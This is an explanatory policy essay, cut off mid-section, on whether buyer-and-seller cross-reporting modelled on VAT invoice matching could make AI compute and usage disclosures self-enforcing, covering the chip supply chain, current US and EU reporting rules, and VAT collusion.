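# Can cross-verified reporting make AI compute and usage disclosures self-enforcing?

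## What is a cross-verified reporting chain, and who is in the AI compute chain?

A cross-verified reporting chain is a system in which the buyer and seller in each sale along a supply chain both report the sale to an authority, which can then compare the two reports. The best-known example is value-added tax (VAT). Each firm pays the VAT due on its sales minus the VAT already charged on its purchases, so a sale between two firms appears in both firms' books. AI policy researchers have proposed a similar comparison of records for computing power (compute), which companies need in very large amounts to build and run the most capable AI systems.

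Suppose an AI developer tells a regulator that it used 5 million chip-hours last month, but the cloud provider that rents it the machines reports supplying 7.2 million. A chip seller reports that the provider bought 10,000 chips for the data centre in question. Running day and night for 30 days, those chips would supply 7.2 million chip-hours, so the provider's figure is possible, the developer's looks too low, and the discrepancy needs explaining. But the developer and the provider could also have agreed to report 5 million before either of them filed. Their reports would then match, and only the chip count would suggest a problem, though weakly, since chips can sit idle. Whether the companies would keep each other honest or coordinate their reports depends on what each stands to gain from the number.

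The alternative is to rely on the developer's own reports. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, warned that self-reporting by AI companies may be unreliable because the companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, also said that self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

### From wafer to user

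The chain starts with the accelerator, a chip built for AI computation, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) that NVIDIA sells for data centres. NVIDIA designs accelerators but owns no chip factories. According to its annual report (NVIDIA, 2026), TSMC and Samsung produce its silicon wafers, SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply its memory, and contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet handle assembly, testing and packaging. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that TSMC alone makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips.

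After the designer, the chain splits into several routes to the final owner, described in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). Some customers buy directly from NVIDIA. Others buy from server makers such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, which build the chips into finished machines. Others go through distributors, which mostly sell to resellers and rarely to the final customer. There are only a few major distributors but many small resellers around the world, and Avellar and Grunewald think following every chip through all of them would not be feasible.

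A chip seller knows much less about customers who buy or rent its chips through other companies than about those who buy directly. In its quarterly report to 26 April 2026, NVIDIA attributed 54% of its revenue to three direct customers (21%, 17% and 16%). For indirect customers, it can only estimate revenue, using information such as purchase orders and product specifications. It also believes that one "AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting from cloud firms that had bought NVIDIA chips. NVIDIA could therefore only estimate how much revenue came from one of the largest users of its products that quarter. It also sorts revenue by where customers have their headquarters, which may not be where the chips go.

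The cloud providers come next. They put the machines in data centres and rent them out. Ownership is concentrated at this stage too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The developers, who build the models, often rent their compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, by contrast, belong to parent companies that own very large amounts of hardware.

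That difference matters a lot for cross-checking. When Anthropic rents from Google, there are two companies, a contract and a bill, but DeepMind gets its chips from Google through an internal allocation, and Google also designs some of those chips. Other roles overlap too: SpaceX develops models and also rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, its competitors. Heim and colleagues foresaw part of this problem and argued that a company should not be able to escape the rules by labelling its usage internal. A rule can make Google file a report about DeepMind, but there is no second company to file the matching one.

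The last link connects the developer to the model's users, who may be people typing into a chatbot, businesses paying for automated access, or the developer's own staff.

Companies along the chain already record what passes between them to get paid, manage stock and clear customs. Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors collect most of the documents in the table. The entry for the foundry's production logs comes from *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for an international registry of chips.

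| Link | What passes | Seller's records | Buyer's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry to chip designer | Wafers | Production logs, invoices | Purchase orders, stock records |
| Designer to server maker or distributor | Chips | Invoices, export filings | Purchase orders, warehouse receipts |
| Server maker or reseller to cloud provider | Servers | Invoices, bills of lading | Inventories by serial number, rack maps |
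| Cloud provider to developer | Hours of access | Allocation logs, billing records, power readings | Bills, logs of its own jobs |
| Developer to user | Use of a model | Account and usage logs | A bill, or nothing |

The cloud provider has the most detailed records. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that providers already log which hardware a customer requested and for how many hours, along with power consumption and traffic between machines. A customer would find the billing data very hard or impossible to falsify. By design, providers usually can't inspect the customer's code and data.

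### Chips, hours and operations

Three units come up all along the chain, and people mix them up easily.

An accelerator-hour is one accelerator in use, or reserved, for one hour. It is the usual unit of cloud billing. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single calculation, typically one multiplication or addition, and legal thresholds for training compute use this unit. To get from hours to FLOP one also needs utilisation, the share of an accelerator's peak speed that a job actually achieves. Avellar and Grunewald give the conversion:

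Compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

The 10,000 accelerators from the example above, each with a rounded peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, would perform about 10^25 FLOP in 30 days at 40% utilisation. At 20% utilisation they would perform half as much, but the cloud bill would be the same. A provider that can't measure utilisation has to assume a figure, so a regulator comparing the provider's hours with the developer's FLOP is partly testing that assumption.

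FLOP and FLOP per second also measure different things. FLOP measures the amount of computation done, which matters if a law applies above a certain size of training run. FLOP per second measures speed, which a regulator can use to judge how much computation a company could do.

AI compute is used mainly for training, in which a model learns from a large body of data, and inference, in which the finished model answers requests. The same accelerators can often do either, and developers also use a lot of compute on experiments that never become a product. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's 2025 compute went to inference and the rest to research and training. A cloud provider's total for OpenAI would therefore be far larger than the training compute of any one model, even if both figures were accurate.

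### What companies disclose

Compute disclosures cover the chips a company holds, the computing time it buys or sells, and the compute used to train a particular model. Usage disclosures cover who uses a model, how much they use it, and how the developer uses it internally.

Companies publish some compute figures, but each chooses its own unit. NVIDIA (2026) reported data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion for the quarter to 26 July 2026, a figure in dollars rather than chips. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of capacity, to start arriving in 2027. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity over time, and it used electrical power as the measure: about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

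Outsiders have to convert all this into a common unit. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) expresses each fleet as the number of NVIDIA H100s, a widely used accelerator, that would have the same peak speed. On that measure, OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold over the two years in which its power grew nine- to tenfold, because newer chips do more work per watt. The estimates have wide margins. Epoch AI puts OpenAI at 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. For Google DeepMind the interval runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million, since outsiders can't see how Google divides its fleet between its own lab, its other products and its cloud customers. Both intervals could be much narrower if a regulator had the provider's allocation logs.

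Those logs would help much less with usage. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably tell large-scale training from inference, because a big training run keeps tens of thousands of accelerators steadily busy and exchanges little data with the outside world. But a provider that sees a cluster serving a model doesn't learn who is using it or why. The user knows, but has no reason to report it. This is like the final sale in a VAT chain, where the buyer keeps no books for the tax office, except that when a developer's own staff use the model, there is no buyer.

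### Who reports on whom

OpenAI's gigawatt figures are a self-report, because the company is describing its own activity. In a third-party report, someone else describes that activity, as a bank does when it reports a customer's interest to the tax office. An example would be OpenAI's cloud providers telling a regulator how many hours of computing they had supplied. A two-sided report exists only when both parties to the same transaction report it separately. Matching means comparing those two reports and flagging any difference.

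Most proposals for overseeing compute combine these in some way, but not all of them are really two-sided. Avellar and Grunewald would have a cloud provider add up the compute of all its customers' jobs and check the sum against the accelerator-hours it billed. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but the provider supplies both numbers and could hide a customer by leaving it out of both.

Heim and colleagues propose a scheme closer to cross-verified reporting. A developer would declare its compute use to its provider, which would check the declaration against its own data and flag any inconsistency for investigation. The two parties have separate knowledge, but the provider also judges whether the reports match, and the developer is its customer.

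Higher up the chain, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that owners of large clusters declare them and that national authorities compare the declarations with sales records from chip makers, distributors and server makers. This reporting is fully two-sided, since the buyer declares what it holds and the seller declares what it sold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that inspectors compare the registry with foundry logs, shipping papers and big cloud companies' purchase data.

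A related method, compute accounting, compares the compute that was available with the uses a company declares for it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes subtracting the declared and verified uses from what the chips could have done, then checking whether enough compute is left over for a forbidden training run. This catches omissions that matching two reports of one sale would miss. It only works for chips the authority knows about, so Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

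In all these schemes, an inspector, an auditor or a provider acting in one of those roles does the comparing. VAT is attractive because of the hope that the parties would do much of the comparing themselves, out of self-interest.

### Three conditions for self-enforcement

A reporting system is self-enforcing when the parties' own interests lead them to report truthfully, with little inspection. Supporters of value-added tax (VAT) commonly claimed that it was self-enforcing well before anyone had tested the idea much. In *No Taxation without Information*, Pomeranz (2015) noted "surprisingly little evidence" for the claim and ran two experiments among more than 400,000 Chilean firms.

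"Self-enforcing" also bundles several mechanisms together. A study of VAT in Pakistan, *Information, Asymmetric Incentives or Withholding*, names three candidates in its title. Withholding, whereby the state collects some of the tax at every stage instead of waiting for the last sale, has no obvious equivalent in a system that only gathers reports. What might carry over to compute can be split into three conditions:

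1. Each party wants a record of the transaction.
2. The two parties want the reported figure to err in opposite directions.
3. Somebody is likely to notice a mismatch and punish it.

The condition about records looks easy to meet, at least where money changes hands, because a cloud provider wants to be paid and a developer wants to know what it paid for. A VAT-paying firm also gains by showing its invoice to the tax office, because the invoice earns it a deduction. But a developer gains nothing comparable when a regulator sees its cloud bill, and might well prefer to keep the bill private.

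In unilateral misreporting, one party files a false figure and the other doesn't, so the reports disagree, as with the 5 million and 7.2 million hours above. In collusive misreporting, both file the same false figure or both leave the transaction out, so matching finds nothing. Opposed interests discourage collusion. Under VAT, according to the development-economics site VoxDev, the seller would rather report too little and the client too much. Any figure they agree on therefore leaves one of them worse off, and that party will want something in return. With compute, a developer close to a legal threshold has an obvious reason to want a low figure, but it is much harder to see why its cloud provider would want a high one. If the provider doesn't care either way, a good customer may not have to offer much for its help.

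Detection depends on the authority. In the economic model of *Value Added Tax Evasion, Auditing and Transactions Matching*, audits alone can fail to get firms to report any sales, while matching invoices intensively enough gets them to report truthfully, though it distorts what they buy and sell. A compute regulator would need both reports, in comparable units, and a penalty large enough to matter to some of the richest companies in the world. It would also have to decide how big a gap counts as a mismatch. The provider in the example may have billed for reserved hours that the developer never used, in which case 5 million and 7.2 million are both true. If the regulator accepts such gaps, a dishonest developer can underreport by as much.

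## What must chip sellers, cloud providers and AI developers report today?

As of December 2026, no US or EU regulator could make the comparison in that example. No US or EU law requires a cloud provider to report how many accelerator-hours it supplied to a developer, or the developer to report how many it used.

Most existing reporting concerns chips and comes from export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports, wants to know where advanced chips go, and especially whether they reach China. Laws on AI developers are newer and deal mainly with safety. Several use training compute to determine which companies must comply, but only the EU's requires developers to report how much they used.

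### Chips

The most routine report is the export filing, which the exporter or its freight forwarder must enter in a federal database, the Automated Export System, before a shipment leaves the US. According to Avellar and Grunewald, BIS, the customs service and the Census Bureau can all read these filings, but the public can't. If a sale needs a licence, BIS also has the application, which gives the quantity and the end user. BIS can therefore add up what an exporter has sent to a particular buyer over the years, but not how many of those chips the buyer still has. Its ordinary record-keeping rules don't require the buyer to keep an inventory.

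Many sales never enter the database. When a US server maker delivers to a data centre in Texas, nobody files because nothing leaves the country. Nobody files either if a company builds a server in Taiwan and ships it straight to Malaysia, although that sale may still need a BIS licence. The domestic gap is probably more serious for anyone who wants to know what the leading developers are doing.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also gets reports from chip manufacturers. It presumes that any advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status or the manufacturer can show otherwise. Section 743.9 of the export regulations, in *Part 743*, requires companies that fabricate controlled chips for authorized designers to report on those designers every quarter. The report gives the designer's name and address, the product names and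 the quantity sold, and includes a know-your-customer form. It is due within 30 days of the quarter's end. The first one covered 15 January to 30 April 2025.

This is a third-party report, and the designer files nothing to match it. It also leaves out the biggest customers. Fabricators need not report on a designer that is authorized and also on BIS's approved list, which has included NVIDIA and AMD since January 2025. So a foundry's sales to NVIDIA, one of the most useful numbers anyone could have about the supply of accelerators, don't have to appear. That makes sense if the aim is to catch an unknown design firm acting as a front for a Chinese buyer. It is not much use for counting the world's chips. (This was the text in March 2026; a BIS rule of November 2026 also amended Part 743.)

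The fabricators' reports contain only quantities, but other reports in the same part of the regulations are far more detailed. An exporter that sends high-performance computers to certain countries must tell BIS the end user, the carrier, the waybill number and the quantities by model and serial number. Even exporters of thermal cameras must list serial numbers for some shipments. Serial numbers would let an inspector compare a seller's report with the machines in a particular rack.

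BIS asks more of foreign data centres that want validated status, which lets them receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each export. They must keep inventory logs and send BIS a report every six months, according to Avellar and Grunewald. When BIS set up the scheme, Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that data centres might also have to admit US inspectors, and that they could move chips within a country only to their other authorized sites.

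Together with the exporter's filings, this is the closest US chip law comes to two-sided reporting. The exporter reports the chips it ships and the data centre reports the chips it holds, so BIS would have to allow for broken, returned and relocated chips when comparing the two. The scheme also covers only operators that apply for it, and those with the most to hide presumably do not apply.

For sales to China, BIS relies much more on the seller. Since January 2026 it has considered licences case by case for chips up to roughly the level of NVIDIA's H200. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) sets out what the exporter has to certify:

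- It must say how many units of the chip it has sold to US customers for use in the US.
- An independent US laboratory must test the chips before each shipment, and the exporter must pass the result to BIS.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers. If it plans to rent out the chips, the exporter must name any intended remote users in countries of concern.

The rule also caps total shipments to China and Macau at 50% of the quantity shipped to customers for use in the US (Federal Register, 2026). The exporter can measure this in units or in total computing performance.

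The cap gives a seller a reason to overstate its US shipments, and an incentive to overstate is unusual in compute reporting. For every two extra chips it claims to have shipped to US customers, it is allowed to send one more to China. The US customers could confirm or contradict the claim, but they don't report their purchases to anyone. The laboratory also checks the seller's chips, but it certifies only how fast they are, not how many were sold in the US.

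The November 2026 rule added another reporting requirement for chip sellers. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Buyers with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the transaction meets certain reporting requirements. Whoever exports or transfers the chips must do the reporting, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). So when a US cloud company equips a data centre in Malaysia, the seller should report the transaction to BIS.

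The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a mechanism for verifying the location of exported chips, which could be an inspection, a statement by the company or a signal from the chip itself. Senators are considering it and two other chip-security bills for the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts NVIDIA among its members, called the mandates "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said people at NVIDIA had told him privately that they could do it.

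The choice of mechanism matters because a signal from the chip would be evidence not written by the buyer or seller, while a company statement would be another self-report. The version of the Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), leaves the choice to the Commerce Department and gives it up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal background, also points out that the inspections are only "periodic", so an operator might anticipate them. Congress was due to release the final text of the defence bill in December, and the Act is not currently law.

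### Cloud access

For years BIS held that its export controls did not cover renting out computing capacity through the cloud. It took this position in 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a restricted chip could instead rent the use of one in a third country.

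Several attempts to get reports from cloud providers have stalled. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US providers to identify their foreign customers and to tell the department when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department appears never to have issued a final version.

Its next proposal, in September 2024, came closer to what cross-checking needs. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it would have required a US company to file quarterly reports if the company trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquired a computing cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second and a sufficiently fast network.

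These thresholds fit together fairly well, since a cluster just large enough to be reportable would need about 29 days at 40% utilisation to perform 10^26 operations. If a developer rented such a cluster for a reportable training run, the owner would have reported the machines and the developer would have reported the run. BIS could then have asked whether the machines were fast enough for the reported run, or whether they had done much more. It still wouldn't have known how many hours the owner had sold to that developer, because nobody had to report that.

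Commerce expected the proposed rule to cover at most 15 companies, and it had already sent the main ones a mandatory survey in January 2024. A company that stopped all reportable activity would have had to keep filing for seven quarters to confirm that it had nothing new to declare. But the proposal rested on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Commerce had not yet made the rule final, and the proposal seems to have lapsed with the order.

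Congress has concentrated on access by foreign adversaries. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. The bill would expressly extend export control to remote use of advanced chips by foreign persons. The Senate does not seem to have acted on it. A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act of June 2026, would let providers report suspected misuse to Commerce voluntarily, according to the IANS news agency's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), so a provider reluctant to accuse a paying customer could choose not to report.

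BIS then regulated the chips inside the data centre. Since 19 November 2026, a company has needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will supply a significant volume of compute to companies that are based, or whose parent company is based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If the data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs the licence. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

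"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H100s. The threshold applies across linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading a customer's computing over several connected sites. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with more than one site assess whether to separate the compute that serves these customers from the rest.

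The November rule helps less with cross-checking than one might hope. BIS can learn from a licence application how much capacity, measured as computing speed, an operator plans to provide to a Chinese customer, but not how many hours the customer goes on to use. The rule also requires data centres, foundries and exporters to investigate who owns their customers, but that duty doesn't itself require them to report what they find. A US provider that rents a vast cluster in Ohio to OpenAI doesn't need to apply for a licence.

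The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, for energy policy purposes, requires data centres whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts to report their energy use and related data every year. These reports give a rough idea of how much computing a site could do, but they don't name its customers.

### Developers

The EU AI Act is the only law discussed here that requires developers to report their training compute. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. A developer could know this before training ends because, according to the Act's recitals, it has to plan its compute in advance.

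The Act also makes developers document how each general-purpose model was trained. Under Annex XI, this documentation must include the training time and the computational resources used, for example as a number of FLOP. Developers give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission lets developers calculate the total compute either from their hardware, much as in the conversion from chips and active seconds to FLOP, or from the model's design. It accepts an error of up to 30%.

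All of this is self-reporting. A developer that puts its training run at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the notification threshold, sends no notification, and the AI Office receives no figure from the cloud provider to check against the developer's. The AI Office can ask questions, but it first needs a reason to suspect that particular model.

The Act is vaguer about usage. The Commission may put a model below the threshold in the top category, and the number of registered users is one factor it considers, but developers don't have to report that number regularly. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly users in the EU every six months. OpenAI has published this figure for ChatGPT's search feature. The figure counts people, so someone who asks one question counts as much as someone who uses the model all day.

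California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses compute only to decide whom it covers. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers must work out whether they have passed this threshold, but they don't have to tell the state the total. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Outsiders otherwise hardly see this internal use, but the summaries cover its risk and not its amount.

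New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws, which both take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act also covers large developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. These developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. New York has already opened registration for them. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of these duties involves reporting compute or usage. An auditor might well look at training records to check whether a company had followed its framework, but the state would not receive a figure it could compare with a cloud bill.

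The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a voluntary commitment at federal level. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Neither deadline involves reporting compute or usage figures. However, the signatories include a chip seller, two companies that rent out compute and several developers, so if the new standards covered compute records, the audits would cover both sides of some transactions.

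Three proposals in Congress go further, though none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes Representative Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. The proposals are mainly meant to find out what models can do rather than to count compute, but a regulator with such powers could presumably demand compute figures too, and an evaluator inside a company could look at the logs directly.

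### Which reports could be matched now

The table lists the reports described above and the main transactions that nobody has to report. The last column shows whether another party reports the same transaction to the same authority.

| Transaction | Who reports it | To whom | Unit | Second party's report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry sells chips to an authorized designer | Foundry, quarterly; may omit designers also on the approved list | BIS | Chips, by product | No |
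| Seller exports chips or servers from the US | Exporter, before shipment | Automated Export System, open to BIS | Quantity per shipment | Only if the buyer is a validated data centre |
| Validated data centre receives and holds chips | Data centre, every six months | BIS | Chips in inventory | Yes, the exporter's filings |
| Exporter seeks a licence for China | Exporter, in its application | BIS | Units sold in the US | No; a laboratory certifies performance only |
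| US-owned firm gets chips in one of the five higher-risk countries | Exporter or transferor | BIS | Exempt transactions | No |
| Seller supplies chips to a US data centre | Nobody, as a routine matter | – | – | No |
| Data centre supplies a Chinese company above the threshold | Licence applicant, in advance | BIS | TPP | No |
| Cloud provider rents compute to a US developer | Nobody | – | – | No |
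| Developer trains a model above 10^25 FLOP | Developer | European Commission | FLOP | No |
| People use a model | Developer, for search features in the EU | The public | Monthly users | No |

Only the exporter's filings and the inventory reports of validated data centres could be matched now. BIS can see both, and both count chips. BIS could also check an exporter's filings against that exporter's licence applications. This might catch careless mistakes, but the same company writes both documents.

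A small change would create a second pair of reports to compare. If US cloud companies had to report the chips they bought, BIS could check the domestic sales that exporters declare when they apply to sell to China. Cross-checking training compute is further off. The European Commission has developers' figures for some models but no cloud providers' figures to compare them with, and the US government is no longer preparing a rule that would collect either.

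## How does a VAT invoice make two firms check each other?

VAT produces the pair of records that compute regulators lack, because it gives the buyer a reason to want an invoice. A firm can deduct the VAT on its purchases (the input credit) only if it holds an invoice on which the seller has stated the price and the tax. The invoice that the buyer keeps to claim this deduction is also evidence that the seller owes tax on the sale.

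### One chain at 20%

J-PAL's *The Role of the VAT for Tax Enforcement* illustrates the tax with a cotton farmer, a cloth factory and a tailor. Suppose the VAT rate is 20% and the farmer (A) buys nothing taxable. The farmer sells cotton to the factory (B) for 100, the factory sells cloth to the tailor (C) for 250, and the tailor sells clothes to consumers for 400. All prices are before tax.

| Firm | Sales | VAT charged | Purchases | Input credit | VAT paid to the state |
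|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, farmer | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| B, factory | 250 | 50 | 100 | 20 | 30 |
| C, tailor | 400 | 80 | 250 | 50 | 30 |

The firms pay 80 in total, which is 20% of the final value of 400. Consumers bear all of it, since they pay 480 for the clothes and have no tax bill to deduct the tax from.

### Cheating at each point

Suppose B tells the tax office that it bought 150 of cotton instead of 100. Its credit rises by 10, from 20 to 30. But A has recorded a sale of 100, and anyone who compares the two sets of books will see the difference. A could also save 8 by recording a sale of only 60, but B's invoice would still show 100.

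This is unilateral misreporting, which Pomeranz calls unilateral evasion, and the firm is hoping that the tax office won't compare the books. Even a comparison doesn't settle who lied. If B recorded a purchase of 150 and A recorded a sale of 100, B may have inflated its purchase or A may have hidden a third of its sale. A computer can find the mismatch, but the tax office needs staff to find out which firm lied, as Hoseini (2014) notes in *Misreporting in the Value-Added Tax and the Optimal Enforcement*.

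A and B could avoid the mismatch by agreeing to leave the sale off both their books. A would save 20 in tax, but B would lose a credit of 20, so the pair would gain nothing. B pays 150 in total whether they report the sale (120 to A and 30 to the state) or hide it (100 to A and 50 to the state), and A keeps 100 either way. Keen and Smith (2007), in *VAT Fraud and Evasion*, describe VAT as self-correcting because the next firm pays the tax missing from the previous stage.

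This check depends on the credit being worth the full 20 to B, which it isn't always. Brockmeyer, Mascagni and colleagues (2023), in *Does the Value-Added Tax Add Value?*, used tax records from 11 countries and found that many small firms never claim their credits. Among firms that declared no input VAT, 45% in Uganda and 79% in Rwanda could have claimed some, since another registered firm had recorded a sale to them. Some of these firms didn't understand the system or had lost their receipts, and others feared that a claim would attract an audit. A buyer that doesn't claim credits loses nothing by agreeing to skip the invoice, and it doesn't file a second report that could be matched against the supplier's.

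The tailor, C, can evade VAT much more easily. If it hides 100 of its sales to consumers, it saves 20, and no other firm's books show those sales. C doesn't need an accomplice, though it may share the gain with customers by charging them less for paying cash. The customers can't deduct VAT, so they have no use for an invoice. According to Pomeranz, several governments have tried to change this by fining consumers who don't ask for a receipt, running lotteries with receipts as tickets, or letting people deduct some of the VAT from their income tax.

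This gap at the final stage matters for the whole chain, as a little algebra shows. Each firm owes 20% of its reported sales minus its reported purchases. Write ŝ for reported sales and ĉ for reported purchases. The state then collects:

20% × [ŝ(A) + (ŝ(B) − ĉ(B)) + (ŝ(C) − ĉ(C))]

If A's and B's books agree, ŝ(A) cancels against ĉ(B). If B's and C's books agree, ŝ(B) cancels against ĉ(C). Only ŝ(C) is left, so the state gets 20% of whatever C, the tailor, says it sold to consumers. Perfect matching makes the firms' reports consistent with each other, but the total is accurate only if the tailor reports its consumer sales honestly.

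### How collusion spreads from the final stage

If C hides more of its sales, say 160 of the 400, it reports sales of 240 and purchases of 250. It then appears to sell clothes for less than it paid for the cloth, and the tax office would owe it a refund of 2. In Chile, where Pomeranz did her study, requesting a refund triggered an automatic audit, and the tax office was suspicious of firms that kept reporting sales below their costs without going out of business. An official who knew roughly how many clothes a tailor makes from a roll of cloth might notice the hidden sales sooner. In the model in *Value Added Tax Evasion, Auditing and Transactions Matching*, how well a tax office can enforce VAT depends partly on what it knows about the production technology.

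So C also has a reason to understate its purchases. It asks B to keep 100 of the cloth off the books. B benefits because it saves tax on 100 of sales, and it can pass some of the saving to C as a discount. B then has the same problem as C, on a smaller scale, so it asks A to hide 40 of the cotton.

| Firm | Reported sales | Reported purchases | VAT paid | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, farmer | 60 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
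| B, factory | 150 | 60 | 18 | 12 |
| C, tailor | 240 | 150 | 18 | 12 |

Every invoice now matches, and each firm's sales and purchases are in the right proportion because every figure is 60% of its true value. Together the firms have saved 32, which is the tax on the 160 of clothes that C hid. The false reports between firms only divide this saving among them and make it harder to see.

Pomeranz gives the condition under which a firm benefits from this kind of collusion. If s and c are its true sales and costs, it needs:

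c − ĉ ≤ s − ŝ

In words, the firm must hide at least as much in sales as in costs. B meets this condition here because it hides 100 of sales and only 40 of costs. It didn't when it left out its purchase from A but reported all its sales. A firm in the middle can therefore join only if its customer is also willing to hide purchases. That customer needs a willing customer of its own, and so on until the chain reaches a firm that can hide sales without anyone's help. So Pomeranz thinks collusion has to start with such a firm, usually at the retail end, and spread upstream. She warns that the whole mechanism could break down this way.

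Getting a firm in the middle of the chain to comply may not bring in any more tax. Suppose B hears that an audit is coming and insists on proper invoices for everything. A now pays 20 and B pays 30. But if C still hides its 160, it gets its full credit of 50 and is owed 2. The state still collects 48, but part of the tax bill has moved from C to A and B. This fits Pomeranz's experiments in Chile, where the threat of an audit raised the tax paid by a firm's suppliers but not by its customers. In practice, C's books would look strange again, so it might decide to declare more.

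### The same tax collected only at the shop

A retail sales tax of 20% would also raise 80 from this chain, all of it from C. Keen and Smith point out that VAT and a retail sales tax are economically equivalent as long as both work perfectly, apart from when the money arrives and what it costs to run them. (The VAT also has to have a single rate and no exemptions, which is rare.)

The two taxes stop being equivalent when somebody doesn't pay. If C never registers, the state loses all 80 under the retail sales tax. Under VAT it has already received 50 from A and B, and C can't claim that back, so it loses only C's own 30. The state keeps the 50 because it collected it early, not because firms checked each other. This protection is weaker if C does register, because C can then claim its credit of 50 and still hide some of its sales. Each hidden 100 costs the state 20 under either tax.

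Early collection does discourage C from hiding too much. Brockmeyer and colleagues describe the VAT paid upstream as a withholding tax, which gives a registered firm a reason to report at least enough sales to use up its credits. For C, that means sales of at least 250. If it reports less, it has to ask for a refund or carry the credit forward, and refunds take about 45 weeks on average in lower-income countries and 79 in Pakistan.

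A retail sales tax can raise much less than a VAT at the same rate. Brockmeyer and colleagues estimated the difference using Pakistani transaction records. They applied the standard VAT rate to the sales that retailers reported making to unregistered buyers and got at most a third of actual VAT revenue. They think even that estimate is optimistic, because retailers would probably report less once the invoices from their suppliers disappeared.

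They give two reasons for the shortfall. Retailers comply less because only one side reports their sales, and firms further up the supply chain are bigger and the tax office watches them more closely. The simulation can't separate the benefit of double reporting from that of collecting most of the tax from large firms before the goods reach a shop. This makes the result less useful for compute oversight, where only the double reporting could carry over.

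### When a false report pays

A firm that cares only about its average outcome will file a false report if:

tax saved > chance of detection × sum recovered

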